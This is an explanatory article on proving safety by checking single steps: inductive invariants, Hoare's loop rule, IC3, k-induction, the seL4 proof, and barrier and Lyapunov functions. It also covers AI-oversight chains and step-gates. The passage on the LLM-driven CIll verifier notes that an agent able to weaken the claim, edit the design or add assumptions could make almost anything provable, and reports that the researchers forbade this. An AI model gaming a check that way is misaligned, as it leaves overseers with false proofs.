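# When checking each step proves that a whole run is safe

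## How a check on one step becomes a claim about every step

An inductive safety argument shows that a system never does a particular bad thing by checking its steps one at a time. The system starts safe, and no single step can take it from safe to unsafe, so it stays safe however long it runs. Computer scientists have proved programs correct in this way since the late 1960s, and control engineers use a closely related method for machines that move continuously. The same reasoning appears in AI safety proposals to train a model on the combined work of weaker models, to have each AI system vet the next one, or to let a system rewrite itself only when the change passes a test.

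Checking one step is useful because nobody can watch every run of a complicated system. Small differences in timing or input produce an enormous number of runs, but one step may be small enough to check completely. We can validly infer from the step to the run as long as the check has the right form, but a check that comes very close to that form may still prove nothing about the run.

### States, steps and runs

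The state of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects what it does next. For a program, that is the values of its variables and its current place in the code. A transition, or step, is a move from one state to another that the system's rules allow. MIT OpenCourseWare's *State Machines* (2015) defines a state machine as a set of states, a start state, and a relation that lists which states can follow which. Several states may follow a given one, so the definition also covers systems whose next move depends on a user or on chance.

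A run is a finite or infinite sequence of states that begins in an allowed starting state and moves from each state to the next by an allowed step. A state is reachable if it appears in some run.

The word "everything" matters in the definition of a state. Lamport (2024) stresses in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that what a program does at any point depends only on its current state, not on what happened before. If part of the past does make a difference, such as the notes an AI agent keeps from earlier sessions, that part belongs to the state, and a description that leaves it out describes a different system.

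### The induction theorem

Suppose that some states are bad, and the aim is to show that no run ever enters one. Choose a property P that a state can have or lack, and establish three conditions:

- Base case: every allowed starting state has P.
- Step condition: if a state has P, then every state that can follow it has P.
- Exclusion: no bad state has P.

A property that meets the base case and the step condition is an inductive invariant. *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (2019) gives all three conditions as Init ⇒ P, P ∧ δ ⇒ P′ and P ⇒ ¬Bad. Here δ describes the allowed steps, and the prime marks the state after the step.

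These conditions make every run safe. To prove this, let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be any run. The state s₀ is an allowed start, so it has P by the base case. If sₙ has P, then sₙ₊₁ also has P by the step condition, because the move from sₙ to sₙ₊₁ is an allowed step. By induction, every state in the run has P, and by exclusion none of them is bad. The run was arbitrary, so the same holds for every run.

The guarantee holds for every number of steps n, and it is as strong at step ten billion as at step ten. The set of states can also be infinite.

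Robert Floyd formulated the principle for programs in 1967. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, Floyd's new colleague Albert Meyer privately wondered how someone so brilliant could be excited by such a trivial observation, and was convinced only after seeing a number of examples. Floyd was excited by how widely such a simple method applied. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) extended the principle to several processes running at once. Lamport's versions of the base case and the step condition are that the initial state is "legitimate" and that any step from a legitimate state leaves the program in a legitimate state.

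Conversely, if a system is safe, then some property meets all three conditions, namely being reachable. Starting states are reachable, a step from a reachable state leads to a reachable state, and in a safe system no bad state is reachable. So a safe system always has an inductive invariant, at least in a language rich enough to express it. This is of limited help, because anyone who could already describe the reachable states exactly would hardly need the proof. The hard part is finding a property that people or machines can write down and check.

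### A counter that never reaches 7

Suppose a counter's states are the whole numbers from 0 up. It starts at 0, each step adds 2, and the only bad state is 7. The counter clearly never reaches 7, and the question is which properties prove it.

| Property P | Base case | Step condition | Excludes 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not 7" | holds | fails: 5 leads to 7 | yes |
| "at least 0" | holds | holds | no |
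| "even" | holds | holds | yes |
| "not 1, 3, 5 or 7" | holds | holds | yes |

The obvious candidate is "not 7", the property we want to prove. It is true of every state in every run, but it fails the step condition, which covers every state that has the property, including states the counter never visits. One such state is 5, and one step from 5 leads to 7.

The proof works if we use the property "the counter is even" instead. The counter starts at 0, which is even, and adding 2 to an even number gives another even number. By the theorem, the counter is always even, so it never shows 7.

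The last row comes from a more mechanical repair, which marks as bad any state that leads to a bad state. Since 5 leads to 7, 5 is bad too, and so are 3 and then 1. The process stops there because nothing leads to 1 (−1 is not a state of this counter). The resulting property is weaker than "even" (it admits 9, for instance), but it meets all three conditions. If the states had included the negative whole numbers, the procedure would have continued forever through −1, −3, −5 and so on, while "even" would have worked unchanged.

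### True invariants and inductive ones

Many authors call "not 7" an invariant, a property that every reachable state has. "Even" is an inductive invariant, which a step must preserve from any state that satisfies it, "even a state that can't be reached" in any execution, as Lamport puts it.

A property can fail the step condition because of states that never occur. If the condition applied only to reachable states, "not 7" would pass, but so would every other true invariant. Carrying out that check would also require knowing which states are reachable, which is the question the proof was meant to settle. MIT OpenCourseWare similarly criticizes textbooks that use "invariant" for anything true of all reachable states, because this usage confuses the goal with the method of reaching it.

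So a proof often needs a stronger property than the one we want to prove. Bradley's *Understanding IC3* gives an example with two variables. Both x and y start at 1, and each step replaces x by x + 1 and y by y + x, using the old value of x. The wanted property, that y is always at least 1, is true, but the step condition fails because the property holds in the state x = −1, y = 1, and one step later y is 0. The proof also needs the property that x is at least 0, which is inductive by itself and ensures that y never falls.

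In a variant of the program, where each step replaces both x and y by x + y, neither "x is at least 0" nor "y is at least 1" is inductive alone, but the two together are. The induction assumes both facts about the state before the step and derives both about the state after it, so the argument is not circular.

The missing fact may involve something that is not part of the property of interest. Frenkel, McMillan and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy*, describe a toy protocol in which a dealer and two players pass tokens. At the start, the second player has none. The first player can always pass a token to the second. When the protocol is active, the dealer can pass a token to the first player. When it is inactive, the dealer can pick up new tokens at any time. The bad outcome is that all three hold tokens at once. This never happens,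 but "not all three hold tokens" fails the step condition. If the protocol is inactive and both players hold tokens but the dealer does not, the dealer can cause the bad outcome on the next move by picking one up. The property "either the protocol is active and the dealer has no token, or at least one player has no token" does work. It depends on whether the protocol is active, which is not part of the definition of the bad outcome. Frenkel and colleagues warn that for real systems such properties can become extremely complex, hard to find automatically and sometimes hard even to check.

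When a step condition fails, the state that breaks it may be reachable, which means the system has a real fault, or unreachable, which means the property is too weak to prove by induction. A failed induction leaves the property unproved, but as *Incremental, Inductive Model Checking* (Bradley, 2013) notes, it does not imply that the property is false.

### Safety and liveness

The theorem concerns bad things that never happen. Many requirements instead concern things that should eventually happen, such as a program finishing or a request getting an answer. In 1977 Lamport distinguished safety properties, which mean that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which mean that something must happen.

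*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the formal definition of liveness alongside one of safety. Both are properties of whole runs, not of single states. If a run violates a safety property, some finite opening stretch of it already rules out every continuation that would satisfy the property. For example, if a counter must never show 7, nothing that happens after it shows 7 can make the run satisfy the requirement. With a liveness property, every finite opening stretch has some continuation that satisfies it. If a counter must eventually reach 100, a million steps spent at 4 do not violate the requirement, since the counter might still get there. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the program finishes with the right answer" combines "it never finishes with a wrong answer"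 and "it finishes".

Showing that each step preserves a property P proves only safety claims. The theorem always concludes that every state in the run has P, and a run that violates this claim contains a specific state without P.

An inductive invariant cannot prove by itself that the counter reaches 100. A lazy version of the counter could either add 2 or stay where it is at each step. Staying put preserves every property, so any inductive invariant of the original counter is also one of the lazy counter. But the lazy counter can stay at 0 forever. A proof that used only the invariant would therefore also show that the lazy counter reaches 100, which is false. The AI proposals have the same limitation, because a gate, meaning a rule that accepts or rejects each proposed change to a system, preserves every property of that system if it rejects all changes.

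A proof that something eventually happens needs a quantity that runs out, such as a whole-number measure that never goes below zero and falls at every step. If the measure starts at m, the run has at most m steps. The original counter's distance to 100 starts at 100 and falls by 2 at each step, so the counter reaches 100 after 50 steps. This proof also checks single steps, but each step must make progress. A measure that never rises is not enough, because the lazy counter meets that condition while standing still. Alpern and Schneider (1987), in *Recognizing safety and liveness*, proved that this division holds for a large class of properties, those that a certain kind of finite automaton can specify. For these properties, an invariance argument is enough to prove safety, while proving liveness also requires a shrinking measure of this sort.

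Adding a deadline turns a progress property into a safety property. For example, "the counter reaches 100 within 50 steps" is a safety property because 50 steps without success refute it. To prove it by induction, add a clock t to the state, which starts at 0 and goes up by 1 at each step. The property x = 2t, where x is the counter's value, is then inductive, and at t = 50 it gives x = 100. More generally, Lamport points out that one can express any safety property as an invariant by adding variables. One can often guarantee progress this way, but must commit to a specific number of steps.

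### What to ask of a step-by-step argument

The property that each step preserves must exclude the bad states, but the property people can check is often not the one they care about. Suppose that each AI system in a chain approves a successor only if the successor passes some evaluation. The induction then shows that every system in the chain passes the evaluation. It doesn't show that every system is safe unless the evaluation rules out unsafe systems, and checking the steps more carefully can't establish whether it does.

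The theorem requires the check to hold for every state that has the property, including states that nobody has seen. A tester who tries the counter at 0, 2, 4 and 6 finds that "not 7" still holds after each step, but has not tested the case that breaks the proof.

The proof covers only the steps that the model allows. If a hardware fault occasionally makes the counter add 3, it can go from 4 to 7. The proof about even numbers is still correct, but it no longer applies to this machine. A model can also be wrong because it leaves out other actors. Lamport considered two processes that share a buffer, one putting messages in and the other taking them out, and showed that it is not enough for each to preserve its own conditions. One process may make a condition of the other false while the other is paused, so the proof must also rule out that interference.

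The theorem allows no error. If a check is right only with high probability, or if a step preserves the property only approximately, the theorem does not apply as it stands, and the number of steps, which played no part in the proof, begins to matter. How much it matters depends on how much error each step can introduce and on whether later steps shrink or enlarge earlier errors.

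## Invariants in software proofs

Alan Turing described a step-by-step method for checking programs in 1949, eighteen years before Floyd. He presented it in a talk in Cambridge at the inaugural conference of EDSAC, an early computer. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) reproduces the text. Turing began with the example of a long addition on paper. If only the total is written down, the checker has to go through the whole sum at one sitting, because of the carries. If the total of each column is also recorded, the checker can take the columns one at a time and then do one small addition. Turing wanted programmers to help their checkers in the same way, by stating what is true of the machine at marked points in the program. The checker could then verify each stretch between two points independently, in any order.

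Turing's example was a routine for n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) on a machine that could only add. Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* gives a modern version, in which the outer loop has the invariant 0 ≤ r ≤ n and u = r!, where r counts the passes and u is the running result. When r reaches n, u is n!. The printed version of Turing's talk contained several transcription errors, according to the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8*, and a corrected version appeared only in 1984.

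By then Floyd had rediscovered the idea, attaching a statement to every arrow of a program's flowchart. For each command, the checker shows that if the statement on the way in is true, the statement on the way out will be true. Induction on the number of commands executed then extends the proof to the whole run. Apt and Olderog point out in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) that this was the first fully formal method, but that it worked only for programs that could be drawn as flowcharts. Tony Hoare removed that limit in 1969 with rules that apply directly to program text.

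### The loop rule

In the modern form of Hoare's notation, {P} S {Q} means that if P is true before the program S starts, and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards. The rule for loops is:

If {P and B} S {P}, then {P} while B do S {P and not B}.

Here S is the body of the loop and B is the test the computer makes before each pass. The first half is the step condition, limited to states where B is true. The base case is the requirement that P hold before the loop. When the loop stops, P still holds, and B must be false, because otherwise the loop would have made another pass.

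Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, applied the rule to a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r. All the variables are whole numbers from 0 up:

r := x; q := 0; while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := 1 + q)

The invariant is x = r + y·q. For example, when the program divides 17 by 5, the pair (r, q) takes the values (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and r + 5q is 17 each time. The proof for all x and y follows.

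| Point in the program | What is true there | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | x = x + y·0 | arithmetic |
| After r := x | x = r + y·0 | r now equals x |
| After q := 0 | x = r + y·q | q now equals 0 (base case) |
| Start of a pass | x = r + y·q and y ≤ r | the invariant, and the test succeeded |
| Same point, rewritten | x = (r − y) + y·(1 + q) | arithmetic |
| After r := r − y | x = r + y·(1 + q) | the new r equals the old r − y |
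| After q := 1 + q | x = r + y·q | the new q equals the old 1 + q (step condition) |
| After the loop | x = r + y·q and r < y | loop rule |

Halfway through a pass, the invariant is usually false because r has already decreased but q has not yet increased. A "step" in this proof is a complete pass, so the proof does not guarantee that the invariant holds when another program reads r and q partway through one.

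### Proving that the loop ends

If y is 0, the program subtracts 0 from r forever. Every line of the table is still correct, because the last line states only what holds if the program finishes. Hoare acknowledged that the rules give no basis for proving that a program terminates.

To prove that the loop ends, we need a loop variant, a shrinking measure like the counter's distance to 100, which here must fall on every pass. In the division program, we can use r. Each pass subtracts y from r, which lowers r only if y is greater than 0, so the invariant must also include "y > 0". The loop then makes at most x passes. Floyd's version of this example required y to be positive.

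Turing had already asked for such a quantity in 1949. The factorial routine has one loop inside another, so no single counter falls all the time, and Turing combined three numbers into one:

2⁸⁰(n − r) + 2⁴⁰(r − s) + k

Here s counts the passes of the inner loop and k marks the position in the program. When the inner loop finishes and r goes up by 1, the second and third terms grow, but the first falls by 2⁸⁰, which is far more than they grow. Turing noted that one can choose the quantity so that it also gives an upper limit on the running time.

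### Why invariants are hard to find

Every safe program has an inductive invariant (its set of reachable states), but no algorithm can find a checkable one for every safe program that uses unbounded whole numbers. If such an algorithm existed, running it alongside a search for bad runs would determine whether any given program ever reaches a given line. This is a form of the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

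Finite systems avoid this obstacle, but an invariant may still be enormous in the language that a tool uses. *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small circuit that computes a + b + c in two ways, storing the intermediate values in registers r1 to r4 and the two totals in d1 and d2. The engineer wants to prove d1 = d2, but this property isn't inductive without the additional fact that r1 + r2 = r3 + r4. That equation fits on one line, but many hardware tools describe states with clauses, each listing alternatives for individual bits ("this bit is 0 or that bit is 1"). Because of the carries, the number of clauses needed for the equation grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of the register width, which is on the order of 65,000 at 16 bits.

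### Searching for an invariant with IC3

The IC3 algorithm, which Bradley designed for hardware, builds an invariant from many small facts. It keeps a list of sets of states F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ, none of which contains a bad state. F₀ contains exactly the starting states. Each later Fᵢ contains every state that the system can reach within i steps, and usually some that it can't.

At each stage, a solver looks for a state in the newest set, Fₖ, that can step to a bad state. If it finds one, IC3 looks for a clause that excludes this state, holds at the start and still holds after a step from the earlier sets. Sometimes a predecessor of the state prevents this, and IC3 must exclude the predecessor first. If this backward chain reaches a starting state, the system can reach a bad state. Once no state in Fₖ can step to a bad one, IC3 adds another set and carries forward every clause that still holds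 after a further step. The proof is complete when two neighboring sets are equal. Every step from the first leads into the second, so no step leaves the set, and it is an inductive invariant.

Suppose the counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 has eight bits. The solver reports that 5, or 00000101 in binary, leads to 7. The clause "some bit differs from 00000101" excludes only 5. IC3 tries to shorten this clause and may get "the last bit is 0", which is true at the start and stays true because adding 2 never changes the last bit. So from one failed step, IC3 can find "the counter is even", the invariant that took some insight to find in the previous section.

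Su and colleagues report that the 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition included 46 cases that no participating tool could solve.

### Assuming several good states in a row

Another approach leaves the property alone and assumes more about the past. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (2000), described this method, now called k-induction. A property P is k-inductive if it meets two conditions:

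- The first k states of every run have P.
- Whenever k consecutive states have P, every state that can follow them has P.

Ordinary induction is the case k = 1, though some authors, including Sheeran and colleagues, number from 0. The method is sound for the same reason as before. The first k states are good, so the next one is good. The latest k states are then all good, so the one after them is good, and so on.

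*Using Dynamic Analysis to Generate Disjunctive Invariants* (2019) gives an example of a proof that needs more than one earlier state. A machine starts with x = 0, y = 1 and z = 2, and at each step it rotates the three values. The claim is that x and y always differ. Assuming the claim for one state is not enough to prove it for the next, because x = 0, y = 1, z = 1 satisfies the claim and the state after it does not. But if three consecutive states satisfy the claim, all three values must differ from one another, and rotating them can't change that.

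Suppose the property is "not 7" and the counter ranges over the whole numbers from 0 up. The proof fails with k = 3, because 1, 3 and 5 are three consecutive states that satisfy the property and the next state is 7. It succeeds with k = 4, because the four states before 7 would have to be −1, 1, 3 and 5, and −1 isn't a state of this counter. The base case also holds, since the first four states of the real run are 0, 2, 4 and 6.

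If the states include the negative whole numbers, no k works, because for any k, the k odd numbers just below 7 satisfy the property and the next step reaches 7. *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* (2015) describes this as a typical difficulty with loop counters, which in practice take only positive values, while the induction also has to cover negative ones. Once we add the inductive fact "at least 0", k = 4 works again.

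Even without negative numbers, k-induction fails on the lazy counter, which may stand still instead of adding 2. The counter could stay at 5 for any number of steps and then move to 7, so requiring a longer run of good states doesn't help. Sheeran and colleagues deal with this by considering only paths that never repeat a state. For the lazy counter, the longest such path to 7 is 1, 3, 5, 7, so k = 4 is again enough. With this restriction, k-induction can prove every true invariant of a finite system. It still fails for the counter on all the integers, where a path to 7 can be arbitrarily long without repeating a state.

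When some k does work, it may still be impractically large. To prove that the counter never shows 1,000,001, k-induction needs k = 500,001, while the invariant "the counter is even" proves it in one step.

### A verified operating-system kernel

The largest software proofs contain thousands of invariants about a program's state. A well-known example is the proof of seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to the hardware. The paper *seL4* describes a machine-checked proof that links an abstract specification of the kernel to its C implementation.

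Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the project, reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covers 7,500 lines of the C and is 200,000 lines long, about 27 for each verified line. People wrote it by hand and a computer checked it. Design, documentation, implementation and verification took about 25 person-years. About twelve of those went into verifying the kernel, and most of the rest went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

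The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code, the handling of the memory caches and the hardware were correct. The project no longer has to assume that the compiler and linker are correct, because an automatic tool now verifies their output, at least for moderate levels of optimization. People have reviewed the remaining low-level code thoroughly, but have not proved it correct.

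One of these assumptions is the base case of the argument. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof applies once the kernel is in memory and in a consistent initial state, which about 1,200 lines of boot code must set up. If that code made a mistake, the kernel could start without the property that every later step preserves, and the proofs about those steps would no longer show that the run is safe.

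### Invariants written by AI

Finding invariants takes much of the effort in such proofs, and a language model can attempt it without anyone having to trust the model. Su and colleagues' system, CIll, uses ChatGPT-5.2 for this. When induction fails, the model receives the state where it failed and can look up the values of individual signals. It reads the chip design's source code and proposes extra assertions, which conventional tools then test. The tools search for a real run that violates a proposal, check whether the proposals exclude that state, and use IC3 and k-induction at k = 3 to try to prove everything together. The model then receives the results and the cycle repeats.

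Su and colleagues tested CIll on 222 checks that three processor designs follow the RISC-V instruction set, a public standard. Three conventional proof engines together settled 146 of the checks within a limit of five hours each. CIll proved 43 of the remaining 76, although one took longer than the time limit. These 43 were all the remaining checks for two of the processors, and most of the proofs needed only one attempt. After the researchers matched the variable names by hand, assertions from a finished proof often led to a proof for a similar instruction in 10 to 30 minutes.

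All 33 failures came from the third processor, serv, which handles numbers one bit at a time. A single addition on serv takes many cycles, and the shortest run that exposes a wrong proposal can be close to 100 cycles long. The search for such runs often didn't reach that length, so the model received little useful correction.

A bad proposal wastes time but can't produce a false proof, because the solver checks every step condition. This holds only if the model can't change what is being proved. An agent allowed to edit the chip, weaken the original claim or add its own assumptions can make almost anything provable. Su and colleagues prohibited all three and counted any run that broke the rules as a failure.

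Eight of the 43 successes are also weaker than they look, because the benchmark replaces real multiplication and division with simpler bit operations that are easier for the solvers. Those proofs show that the processor handles the instructions correctly around the arithmetic unit, but not that it multiplies or divides correctly. CIll ran out of time on all eight with the real arithmetic.

### What a complete proof leaves open

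A specification can be wrong even when it looks obviously right. The division proof shows that x = r + y·q and r < y when the program ends. A program that ignores its inputs and sets x, r and q to 0 and y to 1 also meets these conditions, since 0 = 0 + 1·0 and 0 < 1. The specification does not require the program to leave x and y unchanged. Hoare described the property as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. The seL4 project similarly warns that users may expect behavior that the proved properties do not capture.

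The model of the machine can be wrong too. Turing remarked in passing that the factorial proof ignored one condition, that the result must be less than 2⁴⁰. The routine is therefore right only up to 14!, because 15! is too large. Hoare allowed for such limits by choosing axioms for the nonnegative whole numbers that stay true whether a machine stops when a number gets too big, sticks at the maximum or wraps around to 0. But he also saw that a proof about a program depends on the compiler and the circuits. He wrote that if engineers proved the program, compiler and circuits correct, confidence in the results would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

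Better specifications and models can narrow both gaps. Secrecy is harder, because no condition on single runs can express it. A program that holds a secret bit and publishes the result of a coin toss reveals nothing about the secret, since either output can occur with either secret. If the program publishes a copy of the secret instead, it has two possible runs, secret 0 with output 0 and secret 1 with output 1. Both were also possible runs of the original program, so the new program satisfies every condition on single runs that the original did, even though it publishes the secret.

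Whether a run reveals a secret depends on which other runs are possible. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider called conditions on the whole set of runs hyperproperties. If a proof shows that an implementation does only what its specification allows, then every property of single runs that holds for the specification also holds for the implementation, but secrecy may not.

Induction can still prove some hyperproperties. Suppose a program makes no random choices and its public outputs should not depend on the secret. We can run two copies side by side, with the same public inputs and different secrets, and treat the pair as one system. "The two copies have produced the same public outputs" is then a claim about individual states of the pair, and we can look for an inductive invariant that proves it. The proof covers only the outputs in the model, so if the model leaves out running time, an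 attacker who measures it may still learn something about the secret.

Secrecy can also fail when we combine secure components. Suppose that two components share a random key bit. The first publishes 0 if the secret bit equals the key and 1 if it differs. The second publishes the key and never handles the secret. Someone who sees only the first output learns nothing about the secret, because either value could have produced that output with a suitable key. But anyone who sees both outputs can work out the secret. If the outputs are 0 and 1, for example, the key is 1 and so is the secret. Each output on its own is compatible with a secret of 0, but the first is then possible only if the key is 0 and the second only if the key is 1, so no run of the combined system with that secret produces both.

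## Barrier and Lyapunov functions

The state of a physical system is usually a list of real numbers, such as the position and speed of a car. There are infinitely many such states, and when a system moves continuously, no state has a next state. Control engineers adapt the induction to these systems by choosing a function B that gives every state a number. Unsafe states must have B above 0, and the system must preserve the property "B is at most 0". A function that meets the right conditions is called a barrier certificate, and engineers can use it to prove safety without computing the runs.

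### Barriers for systems that move in steps

For a system that moves in steps, write x for the current state and x′ for the next one. B must meet three conditions:

- Start: B(x) ≤ 0 for every allowed starting state.
- Exclusion: B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- Step: B(x′) ≤ B(x) for every step the system can take.

*Co-Büchi Barrier Certificates for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (Murali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2023) describes the resulting guarantee as inductive. The proof is the same as for invariants. B starts at 0 or below and never rises, so no run reaches a state where B is above 0.

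Induction requires only the weaker step condition that B(x′) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0. Researchers often require that B never rise because this makes B easier to find. If two functions both meet the three conditions, so does their average, and optimization software can exploit that. With the weaker step condition, the average may not meet the condition even if both functions do. Suppose that state a leads to state b, and that one function gives a and b the values 1 and 2 while another gives them −3 and −1. Both functions meet the weaker condition, but their average violates it by going from −1 to 0.5.

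Consider a system with a single number as its state:

x′ = 0.5x + w

Here x could be the number of degrees by which a room is too warm. In each step the heating system halves x, and the weather adds a disturbance w between −W and W. The run starts at x = 0, and the states with |x| above 3 are unsafe.

If W is 1, the interval |x| ≤ 2 is invariant: no run leaves it once inside. If |x| ≤ 2, half of x and the disturbance are each at most 1 in size, so |x′| is at most 2. The interval contains the start and no unsafe state, so every run is safe.

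In general, |x| ≤ c is invariant exactly when 0.5c + W ≤ c, which means c ≥ 2W. If W is 2, the smallest such interval is |x| ≤ 4, which contains unsafe states, so the proof fails. The system really is unsafe in this case, because a disturbance of 2 at every step takes x from 0 to 2, then 3, then 3.5. The largest disturbance for which the proof works is 1.5.

The proof depends on the factor 0.5, which halves the effect of each disturbance at every later step. All past disturbances together therefore contribute at most W + W/2 + W/4 + …, which is 2W. If the factor were 1, even small disturbances could add up without limit, and no bounded interval would be invariant.

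For W = 1, let B be the distance from x to the interval [−2, 2], which is 0 inside the interval and |x| − 2 outside it. From a state at distance d, where |x| = 2 + d, the next |x′| is at most 2 + d/2, so the distance falls to d/2 or less. This B meets all three conditions. The more obvious choice, |x| − 2, does not, because a disturbance of 1 at x = 0 raises it from −2 to −1.

*A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) uses barriers to bound the probability that a system with random disturbances reaches an unsafe state.

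### Barriers for systems that move continuously

In a continuous system, each state x has a velocity dx/dt = f(x) instead of a next state. The rate at which B changes along a run, dB/dt, is the dot product of this velocity and the gradient of B, which lists how steeply B rises along each coordinate. We can therefore calculate dB/dt from the current state without solving the equations of motion.

Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, applied this to systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a heater that turns on and off. For the continuous motion, they kept the start and exclusion conditions and replaced the step condition with dB/dt ≤ 0 at every state. For the switches, they used conditions like those for discrete steps.

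One example has two variables and a parameter known only to within about 10 percent. The starting region contains a point where the system can rest, and a run that starts very close to it may stay nearby for an arbitrarily long time before moving away. A barrier certificate covers every such run, which no simulation of fixed length can do.

To find barriers by computer, Prajna and Jadbabaie took B to be a polynomial with unknown coefficients and turned each condition into a claim that some polynomial is never negative. Software can prove this by writing the polynomial as a sum of squares. For instance, x² − 2x + 2 is never negative because it equals (x − 1)² + 1. Researchers now also train neural networks to serve as B, as in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026).

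Requiring that B never rise anywhere is often too strict, and a theorem that Nagumo published in 1942 allows a weaker condition. Ghorbal and Sogokon (2020) explain it informally in *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets*. If the current state fully determines the future motion, then a closed set, meaning one that includes its boundary, is invariant if and only if the velocity at every point of the boundary is directed into the set or along the boundary. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) mention rediscoveries of the theorem around 1970 and count the work on barrier certificates as apparently another.

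Checking the boundary is enough only because a continuous run cannot jump over it, whereas a system that moves in discrete steps can. For example, if each step replaces x with 4x(2 − x), both endpoints of the interval from 0 to 2 go to 0, which is in the interval, but 1 goes to 4, which is outside it.

The proof also needs a form of induction that works without a next moment. Let P(t) be the claim that the system is in the set at time t. Ghorbal and Sogokon describe several versions of "real induction", one of which establishes P for all times from these facts:

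- P holds at time 0.
- Whenever P holds, it continues to hold for some short period afterwards.
- If P holds at every time before t, it also holds at t.

Without the last condition, we could "prove" that every time is less than 1. That claim is true at time 0, and whenever it is true it stays true for a little longer, but it fails at time 1. With all three conditions, suppose that P fails at some time, and let T be the latest time such that P holds at every earlier time. Then P also holds at T, and therefore for a short period after T, which contradicts the choice of T.

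If a continuous run has been in a closed set at every time before t, it is also in the set at t. A run strictly inside the set stays inside for at least a short time. So only the boundary is left to check.

Motion along the boundary passes Nagumo's test but leaves no margin for error. A point that circles the origin at a constant distance stays in the disc of that radius, but any outward drift takes it out. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) gives a strict version of the theorem for sets that must remain invariant under small perturbations of the motion.

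### How a boundary check can miss a crossing

Prajna and Jadbabaie also stated a theorem that requires dB/dt ≤ 0 only at states where B = 0. The theorem is false as stated, although its condition resembles Nagumo's.

Suppose that x moves to the right at constant speed, so dx/dt = 1. The run starts at x = −1, the unsafe state is x = 1, and B = x³. B is −1 at the start and 1 at the unsafe state, as required. B is 0 only at x = 0, where dB/dt = 3x² = 0, so the boundary condition holds too. Yet the run passes through x = 0 and reaches the unsafe state after two units of time.

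At x = 0 the velocity points out of the set x ≤ 0, so by Nagumo's theorem the set is not invariant. The check on B = x³ misses the crossing because x³ has zero slope at 0, which makes B's rate of change 0 there whatever the velocity. The function B = x describes the same set, but its rate of change at the boundary is 1, so it correctly fails the check.

The fix is to require the gradient of B to be nonzero everywhere on the boundary B = 0. With this requirement, the boundary check is equivalent to Nagumo's condition if the current state determines the future. In *Characterizing Safety*, Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019) use the mirror image of the x³ example to show that the requirement is necessary.

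Another option is to require dB/dt to be strictly below 0 wherever B = 0, as *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) does. If B ever became positive, there would be a last moment before that when it was 0, but B would be falling at that moment and could not become positive next. This condition needs no separate check of the gradient, since a gradient of 0 would make dB/dt equal to 0.

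Suppose that dB/dt ≤ −λB at every state, where λ may vary from state to state and have either sign but stays within fixed limits. Then B can grow no faster than a quantity that grows in proportion to its own size. Such a quantity stays at 0 if it starts there, so B cannot rise from 0. B = x³ violates this condition because dB/dt equals 3B^(2/3), which near 0 is far larger than any fixed multiple of B. When B is one millionth, for example, the rate is 300 times B. The equation dB/dt = 3B^(2/3) has infinitely many solutions that start from 0. A solution can stay at 0 forever, or stay there for any length of time and then rise. The one that rises at once grows as t³, as B does here after the crossing.

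Konda and colleagues prove a general version of this result that needs no assumption about the gradient. It also justifies the barriers that Prajna and Jadbabaie computed, without relying on their boundary theorem, because their software enforced the condition dB/dt ≤ −λB, where λ is a polynomial and therefore bounded on any bounded region.

The freedom to choose λ made a large difference in one of their examples, where a controller that switches on and off must keep a variable between −5 and 5. With λ = 0, which means B may never rise along the continuous motion, the software could prove safety only for disturbances up to 0.005. It then kept that B and searched for a better λ, which raised the limit to 0.625. Another search for B, using the new λ, extended the proof to the intended disturbances up to 1.

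### Lyapunov functions and convergence

A barrier certificate shows that a system avoids unsafe states, but not that it approaches a target. For that, engineers use a Lyapunov function, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. This function, V, is 0 at the target, positive everywhere else and small only near the target, and it must decrease along every run whenever the system is not at the target.

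A Lyapunov function V also limits which states a run can reach. If V starts at 5 and never increases, the run never visits a state where V is above 5. If all unsafe states have V above 5, then V − 5 is a barrier certificate. Ames and colleagues consider this an overly restrictive way to prove safety, because it requires that V never increase, even deep inside the safe region. Beyond safety, a Lyapunov function establishes convergence, which they treat as the control engineer's version of liveness.

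A run may never reach its target even if V falls at every step. Suppose that the target is 0 and V = x. States above 1 move halfway towards 1 at each step, and states from 0 to 1 move halfway towards 0. V then falls at every step from every state except the target. But a run that starts at 2 continues with 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, and after t steps it is at 1 + 2^(−t), so it stays above 1 and never reaches 0.

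A whole-number measure cannot behave like this, since each fall is at least 1. For real numbers, we have to rule out falls that fade away too early. One sufficient condition is

V(x′) ≤ V(x) − γ(V(x)),

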